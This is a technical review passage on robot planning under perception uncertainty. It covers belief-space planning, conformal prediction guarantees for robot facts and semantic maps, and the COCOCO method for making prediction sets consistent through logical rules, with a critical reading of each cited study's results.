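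The researchers excluded the tasks on which the conformant planner sometimes hung, returning neither a plan nor a failure. They did this for all three methods, regardless of which methods succeeded, so the comparison is fair. But a robot whose planner hangs has failed its task, so the success rates would probably be lower on the full benchmark.

RoVLaP comes with a theorem about when the true state is certain to be in the belief set. Let $\beta_f$ be the robot's probability that predicate $f$ is true, and let $s(f)$ be 1 if it really is true and 0 if not. The theorem adds up the errors:

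$$\delta = \sum_f |\beta_f - s(f)|$$

If $\delta$ is below the threshold $\theta$, the set contains the true state. The probability of the true state is at least the product of the terms $1 - |\beta_f - s(f)|$, and that product is at least $1 - \delta$. The states outside the set have a total probability of at most $1 - \theta$. If $\delta < \theta$, then $1 - \delta > 1 - \theta$, so the true state is too probable to be outside the set.

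The condition is very strict. With twenty predicates that are each off by 0.05, $\delta$ is 1.0, so the theorem gives no guarantee at any threshold. This happens even though the robot's belief strongly favors the correct value of each predicate, which makes the true state the likeliest one and the first to enter the set. With thirty predicates and a threshold of 0.9, the average error would have to be below 0.03. A single fact that the VLM gets wrong with 90% confidence would also break the condition. The robot can't check the condition as it works, because it would need to know the true state.

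A second theorem states that planning from the most likely state, rather than with RoVLaP, raises the chance of taking an action whose preconditions don't hold by at least $\theta$ minus the probability of that state. The proof treats a plan made for the most likely state as unsafe in every other state, which is too pessimistic. If the grocery robot planned from its most likely state and happened to choose the bottom shelf, the plan would be safe with probability 95%, not 57%. The theorem also assumes the robot's belief is correct, so the bound's reliability depends on how well calibrated that belief is.

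### Planning over the whole belief

A conformant plan fixes its actions in advance, so it can't include a step like "look behind the bag, and use the top shelf if it is clear". A planner that works in belief space can include such steps. It models how actions change the robot's belief, so an action that only improves the robot's knowledge can be worth taking.

The standard mathematical form is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It specifies the possible states and actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, how likely each observation is in each state, and a reward for each action. The value of a belief $b$ is the best total reward that the robot can expect from it:

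$$V(b) = \max_a \Bigl[ r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b_{a,o}) \Bigr]$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the average immediate reward of action $a$, $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking $a$ and observing $o$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

For the grocery robot, suppose the penalty is 1 for the effort of reaching the bottom shelf and 10 for breaking a jar. Using the top shelf straight away gives an average penalty of $0.40 \times 10 = 4$, and using the bottom shelf gives $0.05 \times 10 + 1 = 1.5$. Suppose the robot can also look behind the bag first, which adds a penalty of $\ell$ and always shows correctly whether the top shelf is clear. The shelf is clear 60% of the time, and the robot then uses it with no further penalty. Otherwise it uses the bottom shelf, with an average penalty of 1.5. If the states of the two shelves are independent and later penalties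 count in full, the average total is $\ell + 0.40 \times 1.5 = \ell + 0.6$. Looking first is therefore the best choice if $\ell$ is less than 0.9.

This calculation has only one decision after the look. If the robot can choose from ten actions at each step, and each action has two possible observations, there are 20 branches per step. That gives 3.2 million sequences after five steps and about ten trillion after ten, so computing an exact solution is impractical for most robot tasks.

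Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez of MIT made belief-space planning more practical by combining it with task and motion planning, in which a symbolic planner chooses the order of actions and a motion planner works out the movements. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion*, published in November 2026, follows their approach. The planner assumes what the robot will observe and makes a single plan. The robot then checks each observation and replans if it differs from the assumption. This avoids planning for every possible observation, but the robot has to replan more often.

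Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of six places. At each place, the most likely observation is that the object isn't there. A planner that always assumes the most likely observation never expects to find the object, so it first plans to visit all six places. The planner in the November study instead assumes that the object is in its most likely location. The robot looks there and, if the object is missing, rules out that location and plans again. A theorem limits the number of new plans to seven in this example, provided that the object stays still, observations are free of errors, and no action cuts the robot off from places it hasn't searched.

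To run such a planner, a robot needs a program that estimates the belief from raw sensor data, and that program is hard to write. The November study avoids this by running the planner only in a simulator and training a neural network to imitate its recorded behaviour from images alone. In the test, a simulated agent had to search a building for a hint showing which of three floor markers was correct, then go to that marker to make its guess. The agent failed if it touched a wall, guessed before seeing the hint or chose the wrong marker.

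The trained network succeeded in more than 90% of cases, while reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, never got above 5%. One of the reinforcement learning agents found the hint nearly every time but never learned to use it. Each method had only one training run, so luck may explain some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

The network was trained in buildings with three to six rooms and did less well in larger ones. It succeeded in 80% of attempts with 8 rooms, 50% with 12 and 36% with 18, with 50 attempts at each size. The abstract reports more than 75% success in buildings with more rooms than in training, but this is true only of the 8-room buildings. The network also has no explicit belief, such as a list of probabilities, that an engineer could inspect to see why it guessed too early.

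### Looking before acting

A robot can gather information without calculating how useful each observation would be. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) replaces probabilities with three values, so each predicate is known to be true, known to be false, or unknown. The planner can use the action of looking into a drawer only while the drawer's contents are unknown.

An ordinary planner requires each action to have a known outcome, but the outcome of looking in a drawer can't be known in advance. The system therefore gives the planner two versions of the action, one in which the drawer is empty and one in which it contains something. The planner picks whichever version leads to the shorter plan. If the robot opens the drawer and the result is different, it replans. The planner treats looking like any other action, so it includes a look only when the goal depends on what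 the robot finds.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on simulated tasks built from real photographs, with ten runs per task. With their method, the robot emptied a drawer of unknown contents in 8 of 10 runs. The best competing method, in which one model described the images and another wrote the plan, succeeded in 1. In a second task, the robot had to find sealed boxes and weigh them to learn which were empty. Their method succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and the competing methods never did. In a third task, where the robot could see everything from the start, both their method and the best competing method succeeded in all ten runs, but the competing method took about twice as many steps as necessary. Zhao and colleagues also demonstrated a real Spot robot inspecting three cups from above and throwing away the empty ones, but gave no success rate.

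Three values are easy for a planner to handle, but they discard probabilities. If a bowl is in the far cabinet with probability 95% and in the near one with probability 5%, its presence in each is "unknown", and the planner will send the robot to the near one first because that plan is shorter. In the drawer task, successful runs took roughly two and a half times as many steps as the shortest solution. The planner also assumes every observation is correct. Once a predicate counts as known, it never becomes unknown again, so a mistaken answer stays in the model until a later picture contradicts it.

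Wu and Yu keep the probabilities, and their robot takes another look only when a predicate that matters for the plan is uncertain. They trained the network that reads the scene using a set of 10,047 synthetic images of tabletops, and it had an F1 score of 0.68. In 50 trials for each of three stacking goals, the robot succeeded 94%, 90% and 88% of the time. It probably succeeded this often despite the network's F1 score because a stacking plan depends on only a few of the predicates. The extra looks raised success by 4.7 to 10 percentage points, depending on how complicated the scene was.

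Wu and Yu also report that their system beat the best POMDP planner by 10 to 14 points and took about 15 milliseconds to plan, compared with more than 100. But they describe the POMDP planners as working directly on camera images, without symbols, so the comparison can't show whether looking at uncertain predicates is better than belief-space planning with the same symbols. The experiments were also run in simulation, where moving the camera is easy and pushing an obstacle can't break it.

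Their rule for deciding whether to look multiplies the robot's uncertainty by the expected information gain and compares the product with the cost of looking. Like a fixed cut-off, the rule does not account for how bad a mistake would be.

Planning for several states can still help after a robot gathers information. Azran and Keren tested this on 115 simulated household tasks, each with two to six relevant facts hidden. Before any facts were revealed, plans based on the most likely state worked in 72.2% of tasks, and plans for a belief set worked in 93.0%. After the researchers revealed one randomly chosen fact and let both methods replan, the success rates rose to 80.0% and 96.5%. Revealing a random fact therefore helped the simpler method less than planning for several states would have, although a well-chosen fact might have helped more. The belief-set method was slow, averaging about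 155 seconds of planning per task before the fact was revealed.

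## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a robot's facts and maps?

PRaVaSS relies on the robot's probabilities, so its belief sets can contain the truth less often than the designer asked for. Conformal prediction instead sets its cut-off based on how the model performed on labelled examples. It produces a prediction set of every answer that remains plausible and guarantees the set's coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the truth.

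### The rank argument

Suppose engineers photograph 99 shelves that were not used to train the VLM and record whether each one is clear. They then give each shelf a score that is high when the model predicted badly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) begins with a simple score, one minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives "clear" a probability of 80%, the score is 0.2 when the shelf is clear and 0.8 when it is blocked.

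The robot now meets a new shelf, whose score nobody can calculate without knowing the right answer. If the shelf comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place when all 100 scores are ranked from lowest to highest. (This ignores ties, which can only raise the coverage.) The new score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. That calibration score becomes the threshold.

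With $n$ calibration scores and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The robot scores each possible answer and keeps those with scores at or below the threshold. The true answer is among them with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Statisticians call the method split conformal prediction because it keeps the calibration examples separate from the training data.

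The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint distribution. Robot data can easily violate this assumption. For example, 99 video frames of one fridge are almost a single case, and they provide little information about the next kitchen.

The guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely badly, but the prediction sets will then be large (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated either. For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling doesn't change the prediction sets, because it leaves all the scores in the same order.

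### From a threshold to a set

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.65. The robot then keeps every answer with a probability of at least 35%:

| Fact | True | False | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear(top-shelf) | 60% | 40% | {true, false} |
| clear(bottom-shelf) | 95% | 5% | {true} |

The top shelf is now undecided. The designer still has to choose the error rate, but the examples determine the cut-off.

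A set can also be empty. Suppose a better VLM has a threshold of 0.3, so an answer needs at least 70% to be included. With 60% for "true" and 40% for "false", neither answer qualifies. An empty set never contains the truth, so it counts toward the permitted 10% of errors. Empty sets occur because the model is confidently right about so many other shelves that the method reaches 90% coverage without covering the doubtful ones. A robot should treat an empty set as "unknown", just like a set with both answers. Replacing every empty set with {true, false} can only raise the coverage.

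Adaptive prediction sets, which Angelopoulos and Bates also describe, use a different score that avoids empty sets. The robot adds answers to the set, from most to least likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold. This method also spreads errors more evenly between easy and hard cases, but its sets are larger on average.

### What the average hides

The 90% guarantee, known as marginal coverage, is an average over all the scenes the robot might meet. If the sets contain the truth in all of the easy 80% of scenes but in only half of the others, the average is still 90%. A robot could therefore meet its target even if its sets miss the truth in half of the scenes with glare on the shelf.

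The 90% coverage is also an average over sets of every size. If half the sets contain both possible answers, and so always include the truth, the single-answer sets could be wrong 20% of the time and the average would still be 90%. A planner acts on the single-answer sets, and their error rate would be twice the 10% the designer asked for. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of different sizes.

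A method can meet its coverage target and still be wrong about rare but important facts. If 95% of shelves are clear, a method that returns {true} for every shelf has 95% coverage and misses every blocked one. Engineers can address this by calibrating separately on blocked and clear shelves. At least 90% of blocked shelves will then have "false" in their set, which is a much more useful guarantee for a robot that might break a jar. The same approach works for other groups, such as scenes with and without glare, if the robot can recognise the group and each group has enough examples.

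An exact guarantee for each individual scene is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. When inputs vary continuously, as images do, a method with such a guarantee would have to return trivial sets, according to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025).

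Localised methods are a compromise that gives more weight to calibration examples resembling the new one. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, found that comparing a VLM's image features wasn't enough to beat ordinary conformal prediction, but applying a non-linear transformation to the similarities made the prediction sets smaller on average. The guarantee still held only on average over all images.

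### How many examples does it take?

With $n$ calibration cases, the permitted error rate can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. An error rate of 1% therefore needs at least 99 cases, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999. With fewer, the method has to keep every possible answer.

Even 999 cases are barely enough for this rate. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, but they collect one and may use its threshold for months. The coverage of that one threshold follows a known distribution:

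$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 cases, the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that many cases sufficient for most purposes. But with 999 cases and a target of 1 error in 1,000, the threshold is the worst score in the collection. There is then a 37% chance that the true error rate is above 1 in 1,000 and a 14% chance that it is more than double that.

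### Covering many facts at once

Errors accumulate across prediction sets just as they do across single answers. If twenty independent sets each have 90% coverage, all twenty contain the truth only 12% of the time.

One solution is to divide the permitted error among the facts. The chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the individual chances, however the errors are related. To cover all twenty facts 90% of the time, the designer can allow each an error rate of 0.5%. Each fact then needs at least 199 calibration cases, and its threshold moves towards the model's worst mistakes, so more facts are labelled {true, false}. Bortolotti and colleagues note that this problem gets worse as the number of facts grows.

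The alternative is to give each scene one score, the worst error among all its facts:

$$s = \max_f \bigl(1 - p_f(\text{true value of } f)\bigr)$$

The rank argument now applies to whole scenes. If the worst error in a new scene is at or below the threshold, every fact in the scene has its true value in its set. For a 90% target, 99 labelled scenes are enough whether each contains twenty facts or two hundred. The method also benefits when errors occur together, because ten readings spoiled by glare in the same picture count as one bad scene. However, the hardest fact determines the threshold for all the others. If the VLM is often badly wrong about whether a drawer is locked, the sets for facts about easily visible shelves grow too.

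Combining the sets gives a belief set for a conformant planner, with at most 32 states if five facts are undecided. The belief set's coverage doesn't depend on the robot's probabilities being right.

### A semantic map with guaranteed coverage

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the worst-error score for a whole map. A simulated ground robot had to cross a 70 by 25 m outdoor area with trees, a car, a truck and a person. It had to stay at least 4 m from the person, 2 m from the truck, 1 m from the car and 0.5 m from the trees. As it drove, a mapping program divided the ground into 1 m cells and gave each cell a probability for every label, including "free".

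Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the method in 50 environments where the correct labels were known. In each, they drove the robot along ten random paths and recorded the worst error in any observed cell at any time. They made the threshold stricter than the basic method requires, so that about 90% of possible calibration sets would reach the target coverage. For a 95% target, the threshold is then the largest of the 50 recorded errors.

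In a new environment, the robot builds a prediction set for each cell it has observed and plans to keep the largest safety distance required by any label in the set. If no path satisfies all the distances, it explores near undecided cells until it finds one that does. In one test, trees partly hid a person, and "tree" was the most likely label for the person's cell. The prediction set also contained "person" and "free", so the robot kept 4 m away.

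Sundarsingh and colleagues compared this planner with two others in 61 new environments. One planner treated the map's probabilities as accurate and added labels to a cell's set until their total probability reached the target. The other used only the most likely label. In the table, map coverage is the share of environments in which the label set for every observed cell always contained the true label.

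| Planner | Target | Map coverage | Mission success | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
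| Most likely label only | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The conformal planner's map coverage was close to each target. The shortfall at the 95% target is about one environment out of 61, so it could easily be chance. Missions succeeded more often than maps were fully covered because a wrong label far from the robot's path doesn't make the mission fail.

The face-value planner had low map coverage partly because its probabilities were unreliable and partly because it targeted 95% coverage in each cell rather than in all cells together. With hundreds of cells, even perfect probabilities could have produced low map coverage. A fairer baseline would have corrected for the number of cells.

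At the 95% target, the two planners differed by about three successful missions, which is weak evidence of a real difference. At 90%, the conformal planner failed about twice and the face-value planner about 14 times, which is too large a gap to be chance. But the conformal planner at its 85% target and the face-value planner at its 95% target had almost the same success rate and path length. The safety came from driving further around doubtful objects, which either method can do. Conformal prediction let the designer choose the amount of caution in advance and roughly meet the target.

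The formal guarantee depends on several assumptions. The robot must know its own pose, so the guarantee doesn't cover localisation errors, which can shift a whole map. The objects must stay still. The sensor must cover all directions and return a measurement for every cell within its view, because the planner treats a nearby cell without measurements as free. If the sensor misses a person completely, no prediction set will contain "person". The simulated camera had only a 90-degree field of view, though this caused no failures in the tests. The score should also cover every possible path, not ten random ones. Results with 1, 5, 10 and 20 paths were similar, except that mission success with five paths was only 89.2%.

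Map coverage fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, and mission success from 96.7% to 93.4%, when Sundarsingh and colleagues changed the scenes but kept the old threshold for a 90% target. They varied the number and position of the trees and changed midday light to dusk or dawn. Changing the trees had a larger effect than changing the light. The new environments were no longer exchangeable with the 50 used for calibration, so the guarantee didn't apply to them, and the robot had no way to detect this.

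In a demonstration on a real robot, more cautious coverage targets also led to longer paths, from 24.4 m at 90% to 24.9 m at 95% and 25.8 m at 99%. This isn't evidence of real-world coverage, because the calibration data came from the simulator. The 99% target also requires at least 99 calibration environments, and only 50 were used.

### Maps from a robot's own route

Many robots have to calibrate on data from their own route because nobody has labelled many environments for them. Neighbouring measurements are then correlated, and the next room may look different from the last. Mahajan, Raghavan and Johansson (2026) studied this problem in *Finite-Sample Conformal Coverage Recovery via Fusion under Degraded Local Guarantees*, using five simulated robots that mapped a 30 by 20 m workspace with laser scanners. Each map cell could be free or occupied. In some cells of the single-robot maps,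 the method wrongly excluded both labels and left an empty set.

Their remedy is to combine the robots' evidence. For each location and label, a robot sends its neighbours an e-value, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the label is true, so a true label gets an e-value of 5 or more at most 20% of the time. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if the robots' errors are correlated. The team can therefore exclude a label when its average reaches 5 and still keep the true label at least 80% of the time.

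Suppose a robot rejects a true label at most 4% of the time. It can send 25 when it rejects a label and zero when it doesn't. If one of five robots sends 25 and the others send zero, the average is exactly 5, so one robot with a good view can settle a cell that the others haven't seen.

With a target of 80%, coverage was 97.6% when all five robots shared their evidence and 99.0% when each communicated with only two neighbours. The map with lower coverage was more useful because it gave a single label to 84.8% of the test points, compared with 43.6% for the other. Points with both labels always count as covered, so a useless map that returned both labels everywhere would have 100% coverage.

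Where the robot team chose a single label, it was right 97–99% of the time. But only about 5% of the workspace was occupied, so a map that marked everything as free would score about 95%, and a map that was 98% accurate could still get two fifths of the occupied area wrong. The proof also assumes that the error rate each robot measured on held-out data still applies at the new location, and the guarantee remains an average over locations. Other methods for handling broken exchangeability adjust the threshold as conditions change.

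### Scene graphs and room names

Conformal sets are less practical when there are many possible labels. Nag and colleagues applied conformal prediction to scene graphs with 150 kinds of object and 50 kinds of relation. They calibrated each kind separately, with coverage targets of 95% for objects and 90% for relations, then combined the sets into triplets such as (milk, on, shelf).

They tested five existing scene-graph models. The object sets had four or five labels on average, and the relation sets had 14 to 17, which gave about 820 to 970 possible triplets for each pair of objects. A multimodal language model, BLIP-2, then used the picture to filter out implausible triplets, such as "hand covered in boat". This roughly halved the sets and lowered coverage by at most 0.3 percentage points, but stricter filtering lowered coverage sharply. Because the filter can discard the correct triplet,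 the conformal guarantee no longer applies to the filtered sets. Even these sets, with about 390 to 460 triplets per pair, are far too large for a conformant planner.

The triplet sets contained the correct triplet only 75–80% of the time. Nag and colleagues had expected at least 85.5%, from multiplying 95% for objects by 90% for relations. But a triplet contains two objects and a relation, so the permitted errors (5%, 5% and 10%) can total 20%, and the guarantee is only 80%. Three of the five models reached 80%.

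Coverage for the object sets was 89–90%, clearly short of the 95% target. Nag and colleagues suggest that the models were too uncertain or that the test images differed from the calibration images. The second explanation is more likely, since an uncertain model should produce larger sets rather than lower coverage. Some kinds of object may also have had too few calibration examples. The researchers ensured at least two per kind, but a 95% target needs at least 19. Calibration also used only objects that the detector had found, so the sets do not account for objects it misses.

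In *Seeing with Partial Certainty*, Xu, Kamat and Menassa (2025) used conformal prediction to match a user's description to a room. Their system used LongCLIP, a 2024 VLM, to compare the description with overhead pictures of the rooms. They tested it on 1,504 rooms in 43 scenes scanned from real buildings. The room the system ranked most likely was correct only about 12% of the time.

When the conformal sets contained 13% of the rooms in a scene on average, or four or five out of 35, they included the right room 53% of the time. Sets of the same size that a language model wrote directly did so 18% of the time. With a person helping in 15% of cases, the success rates were 31% with conformal prediction and 19% with the language model's sets. Conformal prediction was clearly the better way to form the sets, but it couldn't compensate for a weak matcher. A higher coverage target would have required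 even larger sets.

Xu, Kamat and Menassa explain in *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Uncertainty Alignment for Robotic Scene Understanding* (2025) that part of the problem is how the system scores rooms. It divides a total of 100% between them, so the same quality of match gets a lower score in a larger building. If two rooms fit the description "somewhere to sleep", each might get 40%, but if ten fit, each might get only 9.5%. A rule that keeps every room above 35% would then accept both of the two rooms but none of the ten. Xu and colleagues therefore switched to an adaptive version of conformal prediction, in which the size of the set changes with the number of rooms.

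## How do prediction sets pass through logical rules?

A planner works with conclusions as well as observed facts. Whether a robot can reach a fridge shelf, for example, depends on whether the door is open and the shelf is clear. Engineers can use conformal prediction to build one prediction set for the facts and another for the conclusion, but the method doesn't make the two sets agree. A robot could get the answers "door open", "shelf clear" and "shelf out of reach", which together contradict its own rule.

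### Deduction and abduction

Suppose the rule is that reachable(shelf) is true if and only if the door is open and the shelf is clear. Deduction applies this rule to every combination of facts in the prediction sets to reach conclusions, while abduction starts with conclusions and finds the facts that would explain them.

If open = {true} and clear = {true, false}, the shelf is reachable in one of the two possible combinations but not the other, so deduction gives reachable = {true, false}. Now suppose the separate conformal set is reachable = {false}. With the door open, only a blocked shelf explains this, so abduction narrows the other set to clear = {false}.

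This can happen without any new evidence. Suppose a VLM gives "open" a probability of 97% and "clear" 30%. If the errors are independent, "reachable" gets 29% and "not reachable" 71%. With a calibrated cut-off of 25% for the facts, both values of "clear" stay in the set. With a cut-off of 35% for the conclusion, only "not reachable" stays. The facts often need the lower cut-off because the permitted error is split between them. The conclusion can also be right when a fact is wrong, since a mistake about the shelf makes no difference when the door is closed.

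Suppose the fact sets together miss the true combination at most 5% of the time, and the conclusion set misses the true conclusion at most 5% of the time. Then all the sets contain the truth at least 90% of the time, however their errors are related. When they do, a correct rule turns the true facts into the true conclusion, so neither deduction nor abduction removes the true facts or the true conclusion. The revised sets therefore also jointly contain the truth at least 90% of the time.

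The original sets had the same 90% guarantee as a pair, so revision does not weaken the guarantee for a robot that needs both to be right. But revision lowers the guarantee for the facts alone from 95% to 90%, because a wrong conclusion set can now remove a true fact.

The robot has to store the revised facts as combinations of truth values. If open and clear are both undecided and reachable = {false}, three combinations remain. Open and clear can each still be true or false, but they can't both be true, and separate sets for the two facts would lose that information. The list of combinations is a belief set, so a conformant planner can use it directly.

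Sometimes no combination remains, as with open = {true}, clear = {true} and reachable = {false}. If the rule is correct, at least one of the original sets must be wrong, so the robot has good reason to look again.

### COCOCO

Bortolotti and colleagues turn this idea into a general method called COCOCO, which has three requirements. Consistency means that every remaining combination of facts leads to a remaining conclusion, and every remaining conclusion follows from a remaining combination. Coverage means that both the facts and the conclusions have a guarantee. Conciseness means that the sets are as small as possible.

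If $F$ is the set of fact combinations and $C$ the set of conclusions, COCOCO makes a single revision:

$$F' = F \cap \text{abduce}(C), \qquad C' = C \cap \text{deduce}(F)$$

A second pass would remove nothing. Each remaining combination leads to a conclusion in $C$, and that conclusion also remains because the combination supports it. Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the result is the largest consistent pair of sets within the original ones, so the revision removes no more than is needed to make the sets consistent.

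The experiments with COCOCO used eight datasets: four kinds of arithmetic with handwritten digits, two collections of photographs, one of chest X-rays and one of restaurant reviews. All are classification tasks, and none involved a robot. The experiments used two neuro-symbolic models, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks; the latter replaces true and false with degrees of truth. The coverage targets for the facts and for the conclusions were each 90%.

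In the X-ray task, the facts are whether each of four findings, such as a fracture, is present. The conclusion is a severity level equal to the number of findings. The table shows the results for DeepProbLog when its training data included labels for the findings:

| Method | Fact combinations (of 16) | Fact coverage | Conclusions (of 5) | Conclusion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best answer | 1.00 | 47% | 1.00 | 72% |
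| Conclusion set, then abduction | 4.96 | 89% | 1.63 | 89% |
| Fact set, then deduction | 5.30 | 91% | 3.19 | 98% |
| Both sets, revising only the conclusions | 5.30 | 91% | 1.60 | 88% |
| COCOCO | 2.90 | 83% | 1.60 | 88% |

The strongest competitor, from Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, revises only the conclusions. Compared with this method, COCOCO nearly halved the number of fact combinations but missed the true combination in 17% of cases instead of 9%. Because the rule in this task is exact, both methods get the findings and the severity right together in the same 83% of cases. COCOCO's sets are smaller, so it is clearly better for a user who needs both to be right. The larger sets might be better for a planner that uses only the facts. Bortolotti and colleagues did not compare the methods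 at equal fact coverage, which would show how much of the reduction could have come from a lower coverage target.

The benefit varied a lot between datasets. On one set of photographs, COCOCO reduced the fact sets only from 6.33 combinations to 5.85 and raised the share of missed combinations from 8% to 16%. With Logic Tensor Networks, the X-ray fact sets barely changed, from 6.58 combinations to 6.56. That model's conclusion sets contained all five severity levels, so abduction had no basis for excluding any combinations.

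The largest reduction was on a digit task designed to cause reasoning shortcuts, in which a network learns the wrong facts but still gets the answers right. The original fact sets contained all 100 pairs of digits, and COCOCO reduced them to about 12. Abduction from the conclusion set alone also gave about 12, so the whole reduction came from the predicted sum and the rules of addition.

### When the rule is wrong

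Suppose the fridge door is open and the shelf is clear, but a trolley blocks the robot's way, so the set reachable = {false} is correct. If the set for clear contains both true and false, COCOCO removes true, and the robot wrongly concludes that something is on the shelf. The original prediction sets contained the correct values, but the rule didn't account for the trolley.

Bortolotti and colleagues account for such cases with a number $\delta$, the probability that abduction keeps the true facts when the conclusion set contains the true conclusion. If $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate for the conclusions and $\beta$ the rate for the facts, then

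$$P(\text{true facts remain}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\delta - \beta$$

If both error rates are 5% and the rule is correct ($\delta = 1$), the guarantee is 90%. If $\delta$ falls to 0.9, the guarantee drops to 80.5%. A similar formula applies to the conclusions. Engineers can estimate $\delta$ from labelled examples, but the estimate may not hold in a building with more trolleys.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested incomplete rules on photographs in which some classes had identical facts, so the listed features couldn't distinguish a dog from a horse, for example. They calculated that COCOCO should cover the true class at least 62% of the time and measured 89%. But this result doesn't fit their own formula, in which COCOCO can only remove classes from the deduced set. Its coverage therefore can't be higher than that of deduction alone, which was 74%. Most likely, deduction picked one class when two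 were tied, while COCOCO's revision kept both. If so, the incomplete rule removed no true classes during revision, and the 89% is not evidence that COCOCO works well with bad rules.

### Choosing the size of the sets

A doctor may be able to consider five possible explanations but not fifty, and a planner has similar limits. A variant of COCOCO lets the designer choose an average set size and then calculates the coverage. It uses e-values, which the team of mapping robots also used to combine evidence. If $s$ is the score of a candidate answer, with higher scores for worse predictions, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores, the e-value is

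$$E = \frac{(n+1)\,s}{s_1 + \dots + s_n + s}$$

The method averages the e-values of the facts in a combination and removes the combination if the average reaches $1/\beta$. Because the average is still an e-value, the designer doesn't have to divide the permitted error among the facts.

As Bortolotti and colleagues point out, this keeps the guarantee from weakening as the number of facts grows, but wrong answers also become harder to exclude. With $\beta$ = 10%, the average e-value must reach 10 to exclude a combination. If a combination contains ten facts and nine fit perfectly, the tenth needs an e-value of about 100. An e-value can't exceed $n+1$, so with fewer than 99 calibration cases the method could never exclude that combination.

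In the X-ray task, the size limits were an average of two severity levels and five combinations of findings. The revised sets averaged 1.80 and 3.57, and they covered the truth 91% and 89% of the time. Bortolotti and colleagues compare these figures with theoretical targets of 82% and 77%, but those targets apply to the sets before revision. After revision, the permitted errors of 18% and 23% add up, so the guarantee is only about 59%, plus a small correction for cases in which both sets fail together. Because the size limits are averages, an individual X-ray can have more than five combinations.

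### Using the rules alone

A designer can also use rules to shrink a prediction set without predicting a separate conclusion. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) proposes two ways to do this but reports no experiments.

Semantic filtering builds an ordinary conformal set, then removes every state that breaks a rule. For the carton of milk, suppose the probabilities are 0.56 for "counter only", 0.24 for "both places", 0.14 for "neither" and 0.06 for "fridge only". With a cut-off of 0.10, the set contains the first three states, and filtering removes "both places". If the rule always holds, filtering doesn't reduce coverage, because it never removes the true state. COCOCO doesn't guarantee this, because it also removes facts that conflict with a predicted conclusion, and that prediction is sometimes wrong.

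Semantic conditioning applies the rule before calibration. It sets the probability of "both places" to zero, rescales the others, and uses the new probabilities both to calibrate and to build the prediction sets. Ledaguenel and colleagues recommend this for networks trained with the rule built in, because such a network's probabilities may mean little before rescaling. However, rescaling requires a weighted model count, while filtering only has to check each state against the rule.

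In both methods, the cut-off limits the size of the set. Probabilities add up to one, so at most ten states can each have a probability of 0.10 or more. But if the network is poor, calibration may lower the cut-off to 0.001, which allows up to a thousand states.

### Why sets grow as rules chain

A robot usually applies several rules in sequence. It may use reachable(shelf) to decide whether it can store the milk, then use that answer to decide whether it can finish unpacking. UBC's *Specifying Machine Learning Components with Conformal Prediction*, the abstract of a talk, proposes treating prediction sets as specifications of what a neural network may output and passing them through the rest of a program. But the number of combinations multiplies with each additional set. Five images with four possible labels each give 1,024 combinations, and a program may have to run on every one.

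Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* when they built SmartLabel, a tool that infers the program a user wants from examples of that program's output. In one example, a program counts the handwritten numbers above 5 in a list. If the prediction sets for four digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}, the count is either 2 or 3. A user who reads the second digit as 0 will answer 2. A tool that used only the network's best guess, 8, would get 3 and reject the correct program.

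SmartLabel uses abduction to reduce the number of combinations. Suppose it is checking a program that counts the digits below 4, and the user's answer is again 2. The last two digits are at least 4, so this program can be right only if the second digit is 0. That reduces the combinations from four to two. The method assumes that users answer correctly, so the user's answer is a safer starting point for abduction than a conformal set. Across 112 tasks in image editing, image search and visual arithmetic, SmartLabel found the intended program in 98% of cases, after an average of 4.9 questions. Earlier tools, which ignored the network's possible mistakes, found it in at most 65%.

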